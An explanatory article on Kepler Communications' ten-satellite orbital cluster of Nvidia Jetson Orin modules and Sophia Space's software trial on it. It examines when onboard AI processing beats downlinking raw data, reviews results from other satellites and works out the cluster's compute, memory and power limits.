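# Kepler's orbital GPU cluster and its software test with Sophia Space

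## What Kepler and Sophia Space announced

On 13 April 2026 Kepler Communications, a satellite company in Toronto, and Sophia Space, a startup in Pasadena, California, announced that Sophia would test its software for orbital computers on Kepler satellites already in orbit. Ten Kepler satellites, linked by laser, carry about 40 Nvidia Orin processors, four to a satellite. Kepler described the system as the largest computing cluster in orbit. The company had 18 customers at the time and counted Sophia Space as its newest partner, according to Developments Today's *Orbital compute is starting to look less theoretical*, which took both facts from a TechCrunch report.

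Most satellites that observe the Earth send their data to the ground for analysis, and the sending is often the slow part. A satellite in low Earth orbit, up to about 2,000 km above the ground, circles the planet in roughly 90 to 130 minutes and is in view of any one ground station for only minutes at a time. Between passes, the data stay on board. Kepler's main business is a relay network that shortens this delay. Its satellites pass other spacecraft's data along by laser until the data reach a satellite in view of a ground station. The processors also make it possible to do some of the analysis in orbit and send down only the result.

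### Processors, nodes and clusters

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that performs the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, where every pixel needs a similar calculation. The design also suits neural networks, which consist mostly of large tables of numbers that a computer has to multiply and add. A computer's general-purpose processor, the CPU, handles more varied work, such as running the operating system and sending tasks to the GPU. Nvidia's Jetson Orin, the product on Kepler's satellites, puts a GPU, a CPU and memory on one small module. Nvidia sells it mainly for robots, cameras and other machines that, like satellites, have to compute on a limited power supply.

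Such a module can run inference with a modest AI model, but training a large model can occupy thousands of data-centre GPUs for weeks. In training, developers run a model over a large collection of examples and adjust its internal numbers, often billions of them, until its answers improve. In inference, the finished model takes a new input, such as a satellite image, and returns an answer, such as the positions of the ships in it. The uses that Kepler named when it opened the service, in Kepler Communications' *Kepler Deploys First Space-Based, Scalable Cloud Infrastructure Powered by NVIDIA* (2026), include analysing Earth images, combining data from several sensors and interpreting radio signals. These uses all involve processing new data, and none requires training a large model in space.

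A node is one computer in a network, and each satellite in Kepler's network counts as one. Several nodes form a cluster when a user can give them work as a single system. Kepler Communications said that customers could run a job on one satellite or spread it over several, and that the network could move work to other satellites if one became unavailable. Kepler's cluster consists of ten satellites that fly separately and exchange data by laser, whereas a cluster on the ground is usually racks of computers in one building, connected by short cables.

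Kepler and Sophia both call what they do edge processing, or edge computing, which means processing data at or near the sensor that collected it instead of in a distant data centre. The term fits best when a customer's camera rides on the same Kepler satellite as the processors, as a hosted payload. But the data may also come from another company's spacecraft over a laser link, in which case the processor is near the sensor only in the sense that both are in orbit. Kepler Communications' earlier announcement, *Kepler Announces On-Orbit Compute Capacity on Optical Data Relay Network*, offered buyers of its computing hardware the ability to schedule such links for data going in and out.

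### Kepler Communications

Four graduate students at the University of Toronto founded Kepler in 2015, according to the university's *U of T space company launches largest Canadian satellite fleet*. One of them, Mina Mitry, is its chief executive. By early 2026 the company had launched 33 satellites. On 30 November, Boucher (2026) reported in *Kepler Series D raises $615 million, may be Canada's first space unicorn* that Kepler had raised 615 million Canadian dollars (430 million US dollars) in a round led by the investment firm Georgian. The round was more than four times the size of the previous one, in 2023, and brought the total Kepler has raised to more than 650 million US dollars. Kepler intends to spend the new money on more satellites, computing in orbit and surveillance sensors.

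Computing is thus one of several things that Kepler sells. In its announcements of January and March 2026, the company called itself a "satellite telecommunications provider", not a data-centre operator. The March announcement did have "cloud infrastructure" in its headline, and it listed distributed data centres in orbit among the applications that the network could support. Still, the emphasis is on the network. Mitry argued that the processors would allow data to be "processed, routed, and acted on in orbit" instead of waiting to come back to Earth, which supports the case for a better relay service as much as for a computing business.

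The cluster's hardware launched in January 2026, but the cluster did not open for work until two months later. Accounts of the cluster tend to conflate several dates. For example, The Journal of Space Commerce, a trade publication, wrote that Kepler launched the largest compute cluster in orbit in January 2026.

A SpaceX Falcon 9 rocket launched the ten satellites from Vandenberg Space Force Base in California on 11 January. It also carried 30 other payloads, according to Aviation Week's *SpaceX Rideshare Launches Kepler’s Initial Data Relay Sats* (2026). Kepler calls the ten satellites Tranche 1, the first batch of its operational relay network. Each weighs about 300 kg and carries at least four optical terminals, which send and receive the laser beams. Via Satellite (2026) reported that the satellites were bound for a dusk-dawn sun-synchronous orbit, which roughly follows the line between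 day and night. This keeps their solar panels in sunlight for most of the year, which helps power their computers and lasers.

Kepler announced on 16 March that it had commissioned the computing equipment on Tranche 1, which means switching it on and checking it after launch. The announcement gave the number of Jetson Orin modules as exactly 40, while later reports give "about 40". The partnership with Sophia Space followed on 13 April.

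Work on the satellites as a whole took longer. Kepler Communications' *Kepler Delivers Optical Infrastructure for Real-Time Space Operations* (2026) announced on 24 August that the tranche's commissioning was complete, along with commercial relay service to customers worldwide. Kepler had already described the network as commercially operational in March, so the April figure of 18 customers dates from a period when it was selling the service but still finishing its checks on the satellites. The figure is Kepler's own count of customers on its books, who may not all be running jobs on the GPUs, since Kepler also sells connectivity and room for hosted payloads.

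### Sophia Space

Sophia Space is much younger and smaller than Kepler. Leon Alkalai, a former fellow at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, founded it in 2023, according to GeekWire. It grew out of Mandala Space Ventures, a startup accelerator, and its chief executive is Rob DeMillo. On 24 February 2026, seven weeks before the agreement with Kepler, it announced a $10 million seed round from Alpha Funds, KDDI Green Partners Fund and Unlock Venture Partners. Together with an earlier $3.5 million, this brought its total to $13.5 million. Sophia raised another $7 million in June, and w.media's *Sophia Space banks US$ 7 million as space compute race heats up* (2026) put the new total at $22 million, slightly more than the $20.5 million these amounts add up to. Either total is about a thirtieth of what Kepler has raised.

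The investors are paying mainly for hardware that has not yet flown. Sophia's planned product is TILE (Thermal-Integrated LEO Edge, where LEO means low Earth orbit), a computing module about the size of a tabletop. According to Cosmic Log's *Sophia Space raises $10M for orbital computing systems* (2026), each module combines solar power with radiative cooling, and an operator can join several into racks for more computing power.

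Cooling gets so much attention because there is no air in orbit to carry heat away. A data centre on the ground uses moving air or liquid to carry heat from its chips to the surroundings, but a spacecraft can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space as infrared light. Large spacecraft often pump a fluid from the hot equipment to separate radiator panels. Sophia's design is passive, meaning that it has no pumps. Heat spreads through the flat module and radiates from its surface. This saves weight and removes parts that could fail, but the module's area limits how much computing it can do.

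DeMillo told the trade outlet Payload in April that Sophia's systems would sell out if they went on sale the next morning. Nobody can check that claim until the systems are on sale, and Sophia expected to fly its first hardware only in the second half of 2027. To test its software in orbit before then, Sophia needed another company's computers, and Kepler had 40 of them there.

### What the companies agreed

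Payload's *Sophia Space and Kepler Sign Agreement to Demo ODC Tech* ("ODC" stands for orbital data centre) reports that Sophia would upload its operating system, the Sophia Orbital Operating System (SOOS), to Kepler's network by the end of 2026. SOOS would run in an isolated container, a software package kept separate from other programs on the same computer. This would be Sophia's first test of the software in space. If it went well, Kepler could extend Sophia's presence on its network and offer computing to a wider range of customers. DeMillo said the longer-term aim was a shared infrastructure in which satellites with and without Sophia's hardware could work together.

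Other outlets gave the impression that Sophia would fly new hardware. SpaceNews' *Sophia and Kepler to marry orbital compute with optical links* (2026) opened by saying that Sophia would begin "deploying edge compute nodes" on Kepler satellites in late 2026. Norris, in *Sophia To Collaborate With Kepler On Orbital Demonstration*, described a demonstration of both software and hardware, starting the same year. The companies' joint news release probably caused the confusion, since it promised to validate "software and hardware integration in orbit". But Kepler's ten satellites had been in space since January, and no new modules were going to be added to them. Most likely, the "nodes" are Kepler's own satellites once they run Sophia's software, and the hardware is Kepler's. On 19 November, Sophia Space (2026) announced a deployment of software in *Sophia Space Deploys Orbital Computing Software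 Across Multiple Kepler Satellites*, which fits this reading.

The agreement covered a software trial, but the release also mentioned applications that the companies hope such a system will eventually support. These include high-resolution global weather forecasting, military surveillance and reconnaissance, and space domain awareness, which means tracking objects in orbit and what they are doing.

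Kepler had 18 customers before Sophia Space joined, and at least one of them had bought computing from it before the satellites flew: Axiom Space, an American company that is building a commercial space station. Some rewrites of the April news wrongly call Sophia the cluster's first customer. The trade outlet DCD named Axiom as a customer when Kepler first offered computing hardware for sale or lease and still expected to launch in late 2025. Axiom had agreed to buy two computing payloads for its own orbital data-centre business. Kepler Communications' *Kepler Successfully Launches First Tranche of Optical Relay Satellites* (2026), published on the day of the launch, also mentions Axiom, together with customers whose Earth-observation instruments ride on Kepler's satellites.

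The mistake may come from Payload's accurate remark that the trial was a first for Sophia, which is easy to misread as a first for Kepler. "Customer" may not be the right word either. SpaceNews and Payload both described a partnership, and neither gave a price or reported which company, if either, was paying the other.

### The large orbital data centres

The April announcement came during a much more prominent discussion about moving AI data centres into space, and press reports often treat Kepler's cluster as an early example of one. In August the Canadian technology site BetaKit headlined its report *Kepler Communications’ space-based data centres come online*. The headline is not clearly wrong, because the term "orbital data centre" has no fixed size. Axiom uses it for single payloads on a Kepler satellite, while other companies use it for projects many orders of magnitude larger.

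According to Milbank's *February 2026 Space Business Review* (2026), SpaceX applied to the US Federal Communications Commission on 30 January 2026 to operate a constellation of one million data-centre satellites. Starcloud, a startup in Redmond, Washington, has filed for 88,000 satellites. Quartz (2026) reported that Google planned to have prototype satellites by 2027, and that Jeff Bezos had outlined facilities for the space company Blue Origin that would draw gigawatts of power. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Kepler's 40 modules together need a few kilowatts at most, several hundred thousand times less than a gigawatt.

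The large projects differ from Kepler's cluster in purpose as well as size. They are meant to take over work that data centres on the ground do now, mostly with data that start on the ground. They make sense only if launches become cheap enough and engineers can get rid of the heat from very large numbers of powerful chips. Kepler's cluster, which has ten satellites with four small computers each, handles data that are already in orbit. The case for it rests on the cost and delay of bringing those data down, so it could be useful even if the million-satellite plans are unrealistic.

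Reports in early 2026 suggested that the larger systems were not coming soon. Payload's *Sophia Space Raises $10M for Build Orbital Data Center Tech* described the February funding as groundwork for operational orbital data centres by the 2030s. Some of the hardware has developed faster than that date might suggest. Starcloud ran an Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU far more powerful than a Jetson Orin, on a satellite in November 2025, two months before Kepler's launch. Kepler's claim to the largest cluster in orbit therefore rests on the number of processors that work together, not on the power of any one of them. Jewett's (2026) *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX* reported that on 1 December 2026 Nvidia presented a version of Vera Rubin, its computing platform for large AI data centres, redesigned for space with SpaceX.

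## Deciding what to process in orbit

Earth-observation satellites collect more data than they can send down (Foulon, Ramos Medina and colleagues, 2026, *A Generic On-Board AI Processing Chain for Earth Observation*). Radio speed limits downloads, and a satellite can use the link only during its short passes over a ground station, with the next pass one orbit or as much as half a day away. Large files can therefore take several days to download (Deutscher, 2026, *Satellite developer Kepler raises $430M in funding*). Processing the data in orbit takes computing time, however, and some of the original data may never reach the ground.

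### The path of one image

Suppose a customer wants to know which ships are in a stretch of sea. Without processing in orbit, the satellite photographs the area and stores the image until it next passes over a ground station. It then sends the image down, unless older images are ahead in the queue. The ground station forwards the image to a data centre, where software corrects it and runs a model that finds the ships. The customer then receives a list of positions. Most of that time is spent waiting, and most of the pixels the satellite sends show empty water.

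With processing in orbit, the model runs before transmission. A full scene is usually too large for a neural network to process at once, so the workflow that Foulon and colleagues describe cuts it into tiles, runs the model on each tile and joins the outputs into one map or list of detections. *Towards Autonomous Aircraft Surveillance from Nanosatellites through On-Board Inference* (2026), which proposes an aircraft detector for very small satellites, puts a message with target coordinates, confidence levels and times at only a few kilobytes. It also contrasts a delay of hours or days for analysis on the ground with fractions of a second in orbit. That comparison is a little unfair, because the orbital figure leaves out the time the customer still has to wait for a link after the satellite has the answer.

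### When processing in orbit saves time

Processing in orbit is faster when

*computing time + time to send the result < wait + time to send the raw data.*

If the link cannot carry all the raw data, the operator has to process some of it in orbit or lose it, even when the results are not urgent.

The "wait" in this rule is the extra time the raw data would have to wait compared with the result. If both could be sent on the next pass, the wait for that pass doesn't count. A 1 GB image takes eight seconds to send at 1 Gbit/s, so if it is first in the queue, processing it in orbit saves at most eight seconds. Processing in orbit saves much more time when there is a backlog, or when the satellite has a second, slower link that can send a short message immediately but not an image.

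A hypothetical satellite that collects 500 GB of images a day and has a 1 Gbit/s downlink can send 75 GB in a ten-minute pass, so it needs almost seven passes to send a day's data. If it passes its ground station on every orbit, about every 95 minutes, the seventh pass begins nine and a half hours after the first. If it gets only four usable passes a day, the backlog grows by 200 GB a day. Detections from the same images might total 5 MB, which the satellite could send in 0.04 seconds.

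The processor also has to keep up with the camera. The hypothetical satellite collects 500 GB a day, so it must process nearly 6 MB a second. Szywala, Goudemant and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Onboard Marine Anomaly Detection on Φsat-2* that their software would need about five minutes per scene on Φsat-2, a small European Space Agency (ESA) satellite with a low-power Intel chip. At two bytes per pixel in each of the camera's eight bands, that is about 0.9 MB a second, less than a sixth of what the hypothetical satellite needs. A Jetson Orin is much faster than that chip, but with a slow enough model, data would wait for the processor instead of the downlink.

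The right-hand side of the rule should also include time spent on the ground. In *Assessing the Added Value of Onboard Earth Observation Processing*, Thind, Mwangi and colleagues (2026) compared services that map burnt land after wildfires. The European forest-fire service EFFIS takes days to deliver its first information, while the Italian IRIDE programme, which plans to process images on board, aims for minutes to hours. But EFFIS processes its images in periodic batches, and running them more often would remove some of the difference.

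*In-Orbit Computing for Remote Sensing* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) describes two options between sending all the data and sending only the answer. The satellite can send a compressed version of the scene that keeps the parts most likely to matter. Or it can run the first layers of a neural network and send the intermediate numbers to a larger computer on the ground, which finishes the calculation.

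In a simulation of satellites in contact with a ground station, the fastest option depended on the onboard processor. With the widest radio channel tested, processing everything on the ground took about 11.4 seconds. Processing everything in orbit took 23.7 seconds on a slow processor and 8.8 seconds on one nearly three times as fast. Splitting the neural network between satellite and ground reduced the time to 6.7 seconds. Splitting helps only if the intermediate output is compact, and early layers can produce a lot of it.

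When a customer needs only the results, doing the analysis in orbit works better than heavily compressing the raw image and analyzing it on the ground. Zhang and colleagues tested this with land-cover maps, scored by how well the predicted areas overlapped the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. At 0.1 bits per pixel, a map made in orbit scored 0.60, while a map made on the ground from an image compressed to the same size by the same method scored 0.28. The model scored 0.633 on uncompressed images, so mapping in orbit lost very little accuracy.

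### More ground stations, or a relay

An operator can also shorten the wait by renting more antennas. A station near a pole is in view of a polar-orbiting satellite on most of its roughly 15 orbits a day, which is one reason Φsat-2 mainly uses antennas in Svalbard. With 14 ten-minute passes a day, the hypothetical satellite could send 1,050 GB, twice what it collects. NVIDIA's *Space Computing*, a product page, says that space sensors generate more data than operators can "economically" send down. For many satellites, the limit is what the operator will pay for ground stations.

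A relay that accepts raw data at any time further weakens the case for processing in orbit. At 1 Gbit/s, the 500 GB would take 67 minutes to send, which the satellite could spread over the day. An urgent 1 GB image would take eight seconds, and processing in orbit would have to be faster than that to save time. Kepler sells both relay and processing, so its two products partly compete. If another company's satellite has already sent a raw image to Kepler by laser, it may be quickest to pass the image to the ground and analyse it there. Kepler's processors help most when the link from its satellites to the ground is busy or expensive, or when another satellite needs the result.

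Some users still have to wait because the relay does not yet cover all of low Earth orbit. Deutscher reports that Kepler does not expect to reach 95% coverage until it launches the satellites planned for 2028.

### Which workloads fit

The best candidates for processing in orbit have large inputs that are already in space, small results, and a customer who needs the results soon. The table lists candidates roughly from best fit to worst.

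| Workload | Input | What goes to the ground | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship detection by radar | Large radar recordings from orbit | Ship positions | Strong |
| Space-object tracking | Images of the sky from orbit | Positions and times | Strong |
| Missile warning | Continuous infrared images | Alert and flight path | Strong for sensors in low orbit, but errors are very costly |
| Cloud screening | Camera images | Clear images only | Strong on the camera's own satellite, weak on a shared cluster |
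| Language models | Images, or questions from users | Text | Fair for images, poor for questions from the ground |
| Weather models | Observations from around the world | Forecast | Poor |
| Training | Large collections of examples | Revised model | Poor, with small exceptions |

Synthetic aperture radar, or SAR, sends out radio pulses and records the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. A computer has to combine many echoes to produce an image. The recordings are much larger than a list of the ships in them. Mitry, Kepler's chief executive, said satellite companies would benefit from offloading the processing for sensors that use a lot of power, such as SAR, according to The American Bazaar. Aviation Week's *Synspective Plans SAR Data Crunching On Orbital Compute Satellites* (2026) reports that Synspective, a Japanese radar-satellite company, plans to try this with AI on partner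 satellites.

Tracking objects in orbit is similar, since most of each image is black sky. In November the German startup Vyoma agreed to put tracking sensors on ten of Kepler's 2028 satellites. The sensors and processors could then share a spacecraft, so the images would not need to cross a laser link before being processed.

Missile warning has the tightest deadline, because a missile's engines burn for only a few minutes. But many warning satellites are in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, where they are in constant view of their ground stations and can send data down without waiting. Processing in orbit to avoid a wait therefore makes sense only for sensors in low orbit. Even with those sensors, a false alarm could be disastrous, so an operator would want far better evidence of reliability than tests of detecting ships or aircraft can provide.

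Cloud screening is technically the easiest job in the table and saves a lot of data, but it should happen on the satellite that took the image. Sending images to Kepler's cluster for screening would use link capacity that the screening is meant to save.

Running a language model in orbit has no advantage over using a data centre when the question is typed on the ground, because the question has to go up and the answer has to come back. A model that handles both images and text is more useful, because an operator can ask for a new kind of object in a sentence without training and uploading a new detector. *Технологический прорыв* (Лысенко, 2026) reported in June that the satellite company Loft Orbital had run such a model, Google's Gemma 3, on its YAM-9 satellite to classify objects in images. Satellites had already recognised clouds, floods and aircraft, so some coverage exaggerated the novelty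 of this kind of work, including the headline of *In a First For Science, A Satellite Has Identified What It's Seeing* (Nield, 2026).

Kepler and Sophia list weather forecasting as a future application, but there seems to be little reason to move it to orbit soon. With AI, computing a forecast now takes little computing power. The forecast still starts from an estimate of the whole atmosphere, which weather centres assemble on the ground from satellite, balloon, aircraft and surface station data. Processing one satellite's measurements in orbit is a much smaller job that could help produce that estimate.

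Training is the work least suited to orbit, since the examples are mostly on the ground and hours of delay rarely matter. *Learning in Orbit* (2026) describes a small exception, in which a spacecraft trained a model on board to pick out the Moon in thermal images and then used it to stay pointed at the Moon. The spacecraft swung past the Moon in early trials but followed it much more steadily in two runs in January 2026. Training on board makes sense here because the spacecraft both collects the images and uses the result.

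All of this favours inference on data already in space. Data from the ground would have to be sent up specially, so computing in orbit would have to be cheap enough to offset the cost of transmission. Satellite data have to be sent down anyway, so reducing their size in orbit is useful even if the processors are expensive. Mitry told TechCrunch that Kepler wants "more distributed GPUs that do inference, rather than one superpower GPU".

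### Results from other satellites

Several companies and agencies have tested this kind of inference in orbit. The closest match to Kepler's hardware is Pelican-4, an imaging satellite of the American company Planet. On 25 March 2026, it photographed an airport at Alice Springs, Australia, from 500 km up and ran an aircraft detector on its Jetson Orin module. Planet (2026) reported 80% detection accuracy on raw imagery and said the model ran "in moments". It did not specify whether the remaining 20% were missed aircraft, false alarms or both, and one airport is a small sample. Planet has yet to reach its goal of delivering results to customers within minutes.

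Some image analysis is useful only if it is done within seconds. *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), describes JPL's July 2025 flight test on CogniSAT-6, a briefcase-sized satellite. The satellite tilts forward, photographs the ground about 500 km ahead and uses a neural network on an Intel Myriad X chip to find the clouds. It then turns its camera to the clearest strip as it passes overhead. The whole sequence takes 60 to 90 seconds, and choosing the strip must take no more than six seconds. The analysis could be done on the ground in that time only with an immediate two-way link.

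Clouds can block the view of such satellites as much as two-thirds of the time, according to JPL, so the possible data saving is large. The team had flown eight tests by the end of August 2025, enough to show that the manoeuvre works but too few to measure the average saving.

CogniSAT-6 had already run simpler models more than 30 times. In one run, days after the autumn 2024 floods near Valencia, it found that 21% of the observed area was under water (JPL, 2025). A rescue service could use that number before it had the image. SatNews' *Ubotica Demonstrates Autonomous Onboard Satellite Scheduling for Maritime Surveillance* (2026) covers the next step by Ubotica, the Irish company that built the satellite's AI payload, which is scheduling observations on board for maritime surveillance.

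The Munich company OroraTech has come closer to a regular service. It looks for wildfires with nine satellites that carry the Jetson Xavier NX, a module from the generation before Orin. *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (Rötzer, Pörtge and colleagues, 2026) describes models smaller than 1 MB, the fastest of which processes eight image tiles in 65 milliseconds. Only about one in 5,500 usable pixels in the training data showed fire, so an alert can leave out nearly all of the image.

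The accuracy figures come from 124 recorded scenes. The best model reached an F1 score of 0.744 and the fastest 0.69. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real fires the model finds, and 1 is perfect. Every test scene contained at least one confirmed fire, but most scenes in daily use would contain none, so false alarms could make up a larger share of alerts. OroraTech's target is an alert within ten minutes of the satellite's pass, which fast computing alone does not guarantee.

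In all these tests, a satellite processed images from its own camera. The tests are good evidence that small AI models can do useful work in orbit, but weaker evidence that a shared cluster such as Kepler's can, because the images may first have to be sent from another spacecraft. Synspective's planned demonstration would be a closer test of a shared cluster.

### The cost of discarding raw data

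If an onboard model misses a ship and the satellite deletes the image, nobody on the ground can find the mistake. Zhang and colleagues consider this the main limitation of doing all the processing in orbit. At the accuracies Planet and OroraTech reported, such misses would happen often.

Models do worst on scenes unlike their training data, and a new satellite camera can make every scene differ from that data. Szywala and colleagues had to train their Φsat-2 software, which maps algae, sediment and oil at sea, before launch on images simulated from another satellite's pictures. The software ran correctly in orbit, and on the one image checked, its maps matched those from a ground computer in all but 0.04% of pixels. But it performed badly on real images, marking large areas of normal sea as anomalies, mostly as sediment. The simulated images differed from the real ones in brightness scale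 and detail, which a test of whether the program runs as intended could not reveal.

The team could repair the model because it had received the raw images from orbit. It labelled 24 of them, retrained the model on 16, and tested the software on the other eight. Each stage had an F1 score above 94%, but Szywala and colleagues caution that the test set is small and that their new grading is more lenient about ambiguous water. They have not yet uploaded the new version or tested it in orbit.

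ESA originally planned for Φsat-2 to send down only the output of its AI applications. During commissioning, ESA decided to give users the underlying images as well, to help them develop and train their software, according to its *Φsat-2 begins science phase for AI Earth images* (2025). Raw images also have uses that nobody anticipated when they were taken. For example, they could show when construction of a new harbour began, which an archive of ship positions would not.

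The usual remedy is to send the result first and the raw data later, when the link is free. This gives the customer a quick answer and delays the decision to delete the raw data, but it requires storage. Kepler's satellites have several terabytes each, though the hypothetical satellite would fill 4 TB in eight days. Thind and colleagues describe a system for IRIDE that produces the burnt-area map on the satellite or on the ground, depending on urgency, cloud cover and data quality.

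When the satellite can never send down all its raw data, it can send small pieces of the image around each detection and around places where the model was unsure. A thousand pieces, each 256 pixels square with four colour bands, come to about half a gigabyte, or four seconds on a 1 Gbit/s link. But choosing pieces this way depends on sensible confidence scores, and Zhang and colleagues note that these are hard to get right on unfamiliar scenes, where they matter most. Because a model can be confidently wrong, it is also worth sending a random sample of the images in which it found nothing, so that people can estimate how much it misses. For the hypothetical satellite, a sample of 1% would take 40 seconds of a pass.

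Stronger compression can keep a rough copy of everything else. An ESA application on Φsat-2 compresses images with a neural network for reconstruction on the ground. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a similar method needed about a seventh as many bits as the common JPEG2000 format for images of similar visual quality. But the decoder fills in plausible detail, so a reconstructed image can look sharp and still be missing a small object, such as a boat, that someone later wants to find.

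## How much the forty processors can compute

Alongside its four Jetson Orin modules, each 300 kg Tranche 1 satellite offers ordinary CPU processing, according to Kepler Communications' *Kepler Announces Launch Date for First Tranche of Optical Satellites* (2025), and terabytes of solid-state storage, according to SatNews. But Kepler has not disclosed which Orin it flies. The name covers seven modules, and the fastest has eight times the rated speed and 16 times the memory of the slowest. NVIDIA gives these specifications:

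| Module | Rated speed (trillion 8-bit operations a second) | Memory | Memory speed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGX Orin 64GB | 275 | 64 GB | 205 GB/s | 15–60 W |
| AGX Orin Industrial | 248 | 64 GB, with error correction | 205 GB/s | 15–75 W |
| AGX Orin 32GB | 241 | 32 GB | 205 GB/s | 15–60 W |
| Orin NX 16GB | 157 | 16 GB | 102 GB/s | 10–40 W |
| Orin NX 8GB | 117 | 8 GB | 102 GB/s | 10–40 W |
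| Orin Nano 8GB | 67 | 8 GB | 102 GB/s | 7–25 W |
| Orin Nano 4GB | 34 | 4 GB | 51 GB/s | 7–25 W |

A 300 kg satellite can power four modules of any type in the table, so its size doesn't show which type it carries. The Industrial version is a reasonable guess, because its error-correcting memory would make it a natural choice for orbit.

### The upper bound

If all forty modules are the 64 GB AGX Orin, the cluster's rated speed is 40 × 275, or 11,000, trillion operations a second, and the modules draw 40 × 60 W, or 2.4 kW. NVIDIA rates one H100, the data-centre GPU that Starcloud flew in 2025, at 3,958 trillion operations a second on the same scale, so the cluster's rated speed is less than that of three H100s. If Kepler chose the smallest Orin, the cluster's rated speed is about a third of one H100's.

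Forty large Orins would also need slightly more power than three H100s, which draw up to 700 W each, or 2.1 kW in total. But the Orins are small, so an operator can spread them over ten satellites and switch them off one at a time.

All these speeds are for 8-bit arithmetic. An 8-bit whole number can take only 256 values. Developers usually train a neural network with 16-bit or 32-bit numbers, then round the finished model's numbers to 8 bits, using scale factors so that the 256 values cover the range the model needs. Rounding makes the model slightly less accurate, but it cuts the model's memory to a half or a quarter and lets the chip do more multiplications at once. On an Orin's GPU, 16-bit arithmetic runs at half the 8-bit rate.

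The ratings also assume sparsity, meaning that many of the model's numbers are zero. Developers can often set two numbers in every group of four to zero without much harm, usually after some retraining. The GPU then skips the multiplications by zero, but Nvidia counts them as if the chip had done them. For a model without sparsity, Nvidia rates the largest Orin at 138 trillion operations a second, half the headline figure.

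The headline figure of 275 trillion operations a second also combines different parts of the chip. Ditty (2022), in *NVIDIA Orin System-on-Chip*, attributes 170 trillion to the GPU and 105 trillion to separate accelerators, which handle only certain kinds of neural-network layer. A program that runs a non-sparse model on the GPU alone can reach at most 85 trillion operations a second, or 3,400 trillion across forty modules. The H100's rating also halves without sparsity, to 1,979 trillion, so under these conditions the cluster's peak rate equals that of about 1.7 H100s.

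Even 85 trillion is an upper limit, because the chip often has to wait for data. The largest Orin can read 205 GB a second from its memory. To sustain 138 trillion operations a second, it would have to perform about 670 operations on every byte it reads. Image networks can get closer to that ratio by reusing the same numbers across thousands of pixels. A language model answering one question at a time uses each number only about once per word, so the arithmetic units are idle almost all the time.

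### Sizing a vision job

To size a job, a customer has to check that the model fits in one module's memory, that the module can process data as fast as it arrives, and that the satellite has enough power to run it.

The hypothetical satellite that collects 500 GB of images a day records about 720,000 pixels a second on average, if each pixel takes eight bytes (four colour bands at two bytes each). A ship detector that takes tiles of 960 by 544 pixels must process 1.4 tiles a second to keep up, or about two if the tiles overlap so that a ship cut off at the edge of one tile appears whole in the next.

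*NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin*, a technical reference for developers of self-driving cars, lists a speed of 346 images a second for PeopleNet on the largest Orin with its accelerators running. PeopleNet is an Nvidia detector that finds people in camera footage, and it takes images the same size as the tiles. A ship detector would differ in several ways, including the fourth colour band, and an individual's reference page is not the best evidence for a benchmark. But the listed speed is more than 170 times the speed needed, so the exact number hardly matters. If speed falls in proportion to the chip's rating, the smallest Orin would process about 43 tiles a second, and would just keep up even with a detector twenty times as demanding.

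PeopleNet can also run in 4 GB of memory, with room left for the operating system. This version has roughly 11 million parameters, which take up 11 MB at 8 bits each. A tile takes 4 MB, and the network's intermediate results take some tens of megabytes.

The choice of module matters more when a customer wants one image quickly. A 1 GB image has 125 million pixels, or about 345 overlapping tiles. The largest Orin would need one second to process them and the smallest about eight. Sending the image to the ground over an idle 1 Gbit/s link also takes eight seconds, so the customer would gain no time by processing it in orbit on the smallest Orin. Reading the image from storage, correcting its brightness and cutting it into tiles would add to both computing times, and the CPU usually does much of that work.

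### Sizing a language model

A language model has very different requirements. A model with 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, is small by current standards. At 8 bits per parameter, it takes up 8 GB. It also needs around 1 GB of working memory for every several thousand words it has processed, in a typical design, and the operating system and other programs might take 2 GB. The total of 11 GB fits on a 16 GB Orin NX but not on any of the 8 GB modules, unless the developers round the parameters to 4 bits and accept a larger loss of accuracy.

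Memory speed determines how fast the model can write. The model produces text one token (a short word or part of a longer one) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read nearly all the parameters from memory. At 205 GB/s, the largest Orin can read 8 GB about 25 times a second, so it can produce at most 25 tokens a second for one user. The Orin NX, with half the memory speed, can produce at most 13. A 200-word description of a satellite image, about 270 tokens, would take at least 11 seconds on the largest Orin and 21 on the Orin NX.

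Each token requires about two operations per parameter, or 16 billion. At 25 tokens a second, that is 0.4 trillion operations a second, or 0.3% of the 138 trillion that the module can do without sparsity. Answering several questions together would use more of this capacity, because the module could use each reading of the parameters for all the questions. An operator with thousands of images to describe could easily do this, but it would not help someone waiting for a single answer.

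Forty of the largest modules would have 2,560 GB of memory in total, as much as 32 H100s with 80 GB each. That is enough to hold a model with over a trillion parameters, but the memory is divided into 64 GB modules on ten satellites. Modules that share one model have to exchange intermediate results for every token, so the laser links would limit the speed of a model spread over several satellites. A 70-billion-parameter model with its weights rounded to 4 bits would take 35 GB and fit on one of the largest modules, but it would generate fewer than six tokens a second.

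### Power in sunlight and in shadow

*Kepler Hosted* (2026), Kepler Communications' brochure for customers who want to fly their own equipment, lists an average payload power of at least 400 W over an orbit, even at the end of the satellite's five-year design life. Kepler has not said whether the Orin modules share this supply. If they do, four large modules at full power would take 240 W and leave 160 W for a customer's sensor. A sensor that needed 300 W would leave 25 W for each module, enough to run it, but more slowly.

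The power supply also depends on the satellite's position. On a fully sunlit orbit, the solar panels can power the modules directly. In Kepler's dusk-dawn orbit, the satellites pass through the Earth's shadow only during some weeks around one solstice, for up to about 20 minutes of each 95-minute orbit. Running four modules at 60 W each through the shadow takes 80 watt-hours from the battery. To recharge it in the remaining 75 minutes, the panels must supply an extra 64 W, or 304 W in total, and somewhat more to cover charging losses.

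The dusk-dawn orbit reduces the load on the battery and solar panels. A satellite that crosses the equator around noon and midnight spends about 35 minutes of every orbit in shadow year-round. The same four modules would take 140 watt-hours from its battery each time, and its panels would have to supply 380 W in sunlight to keep them running.

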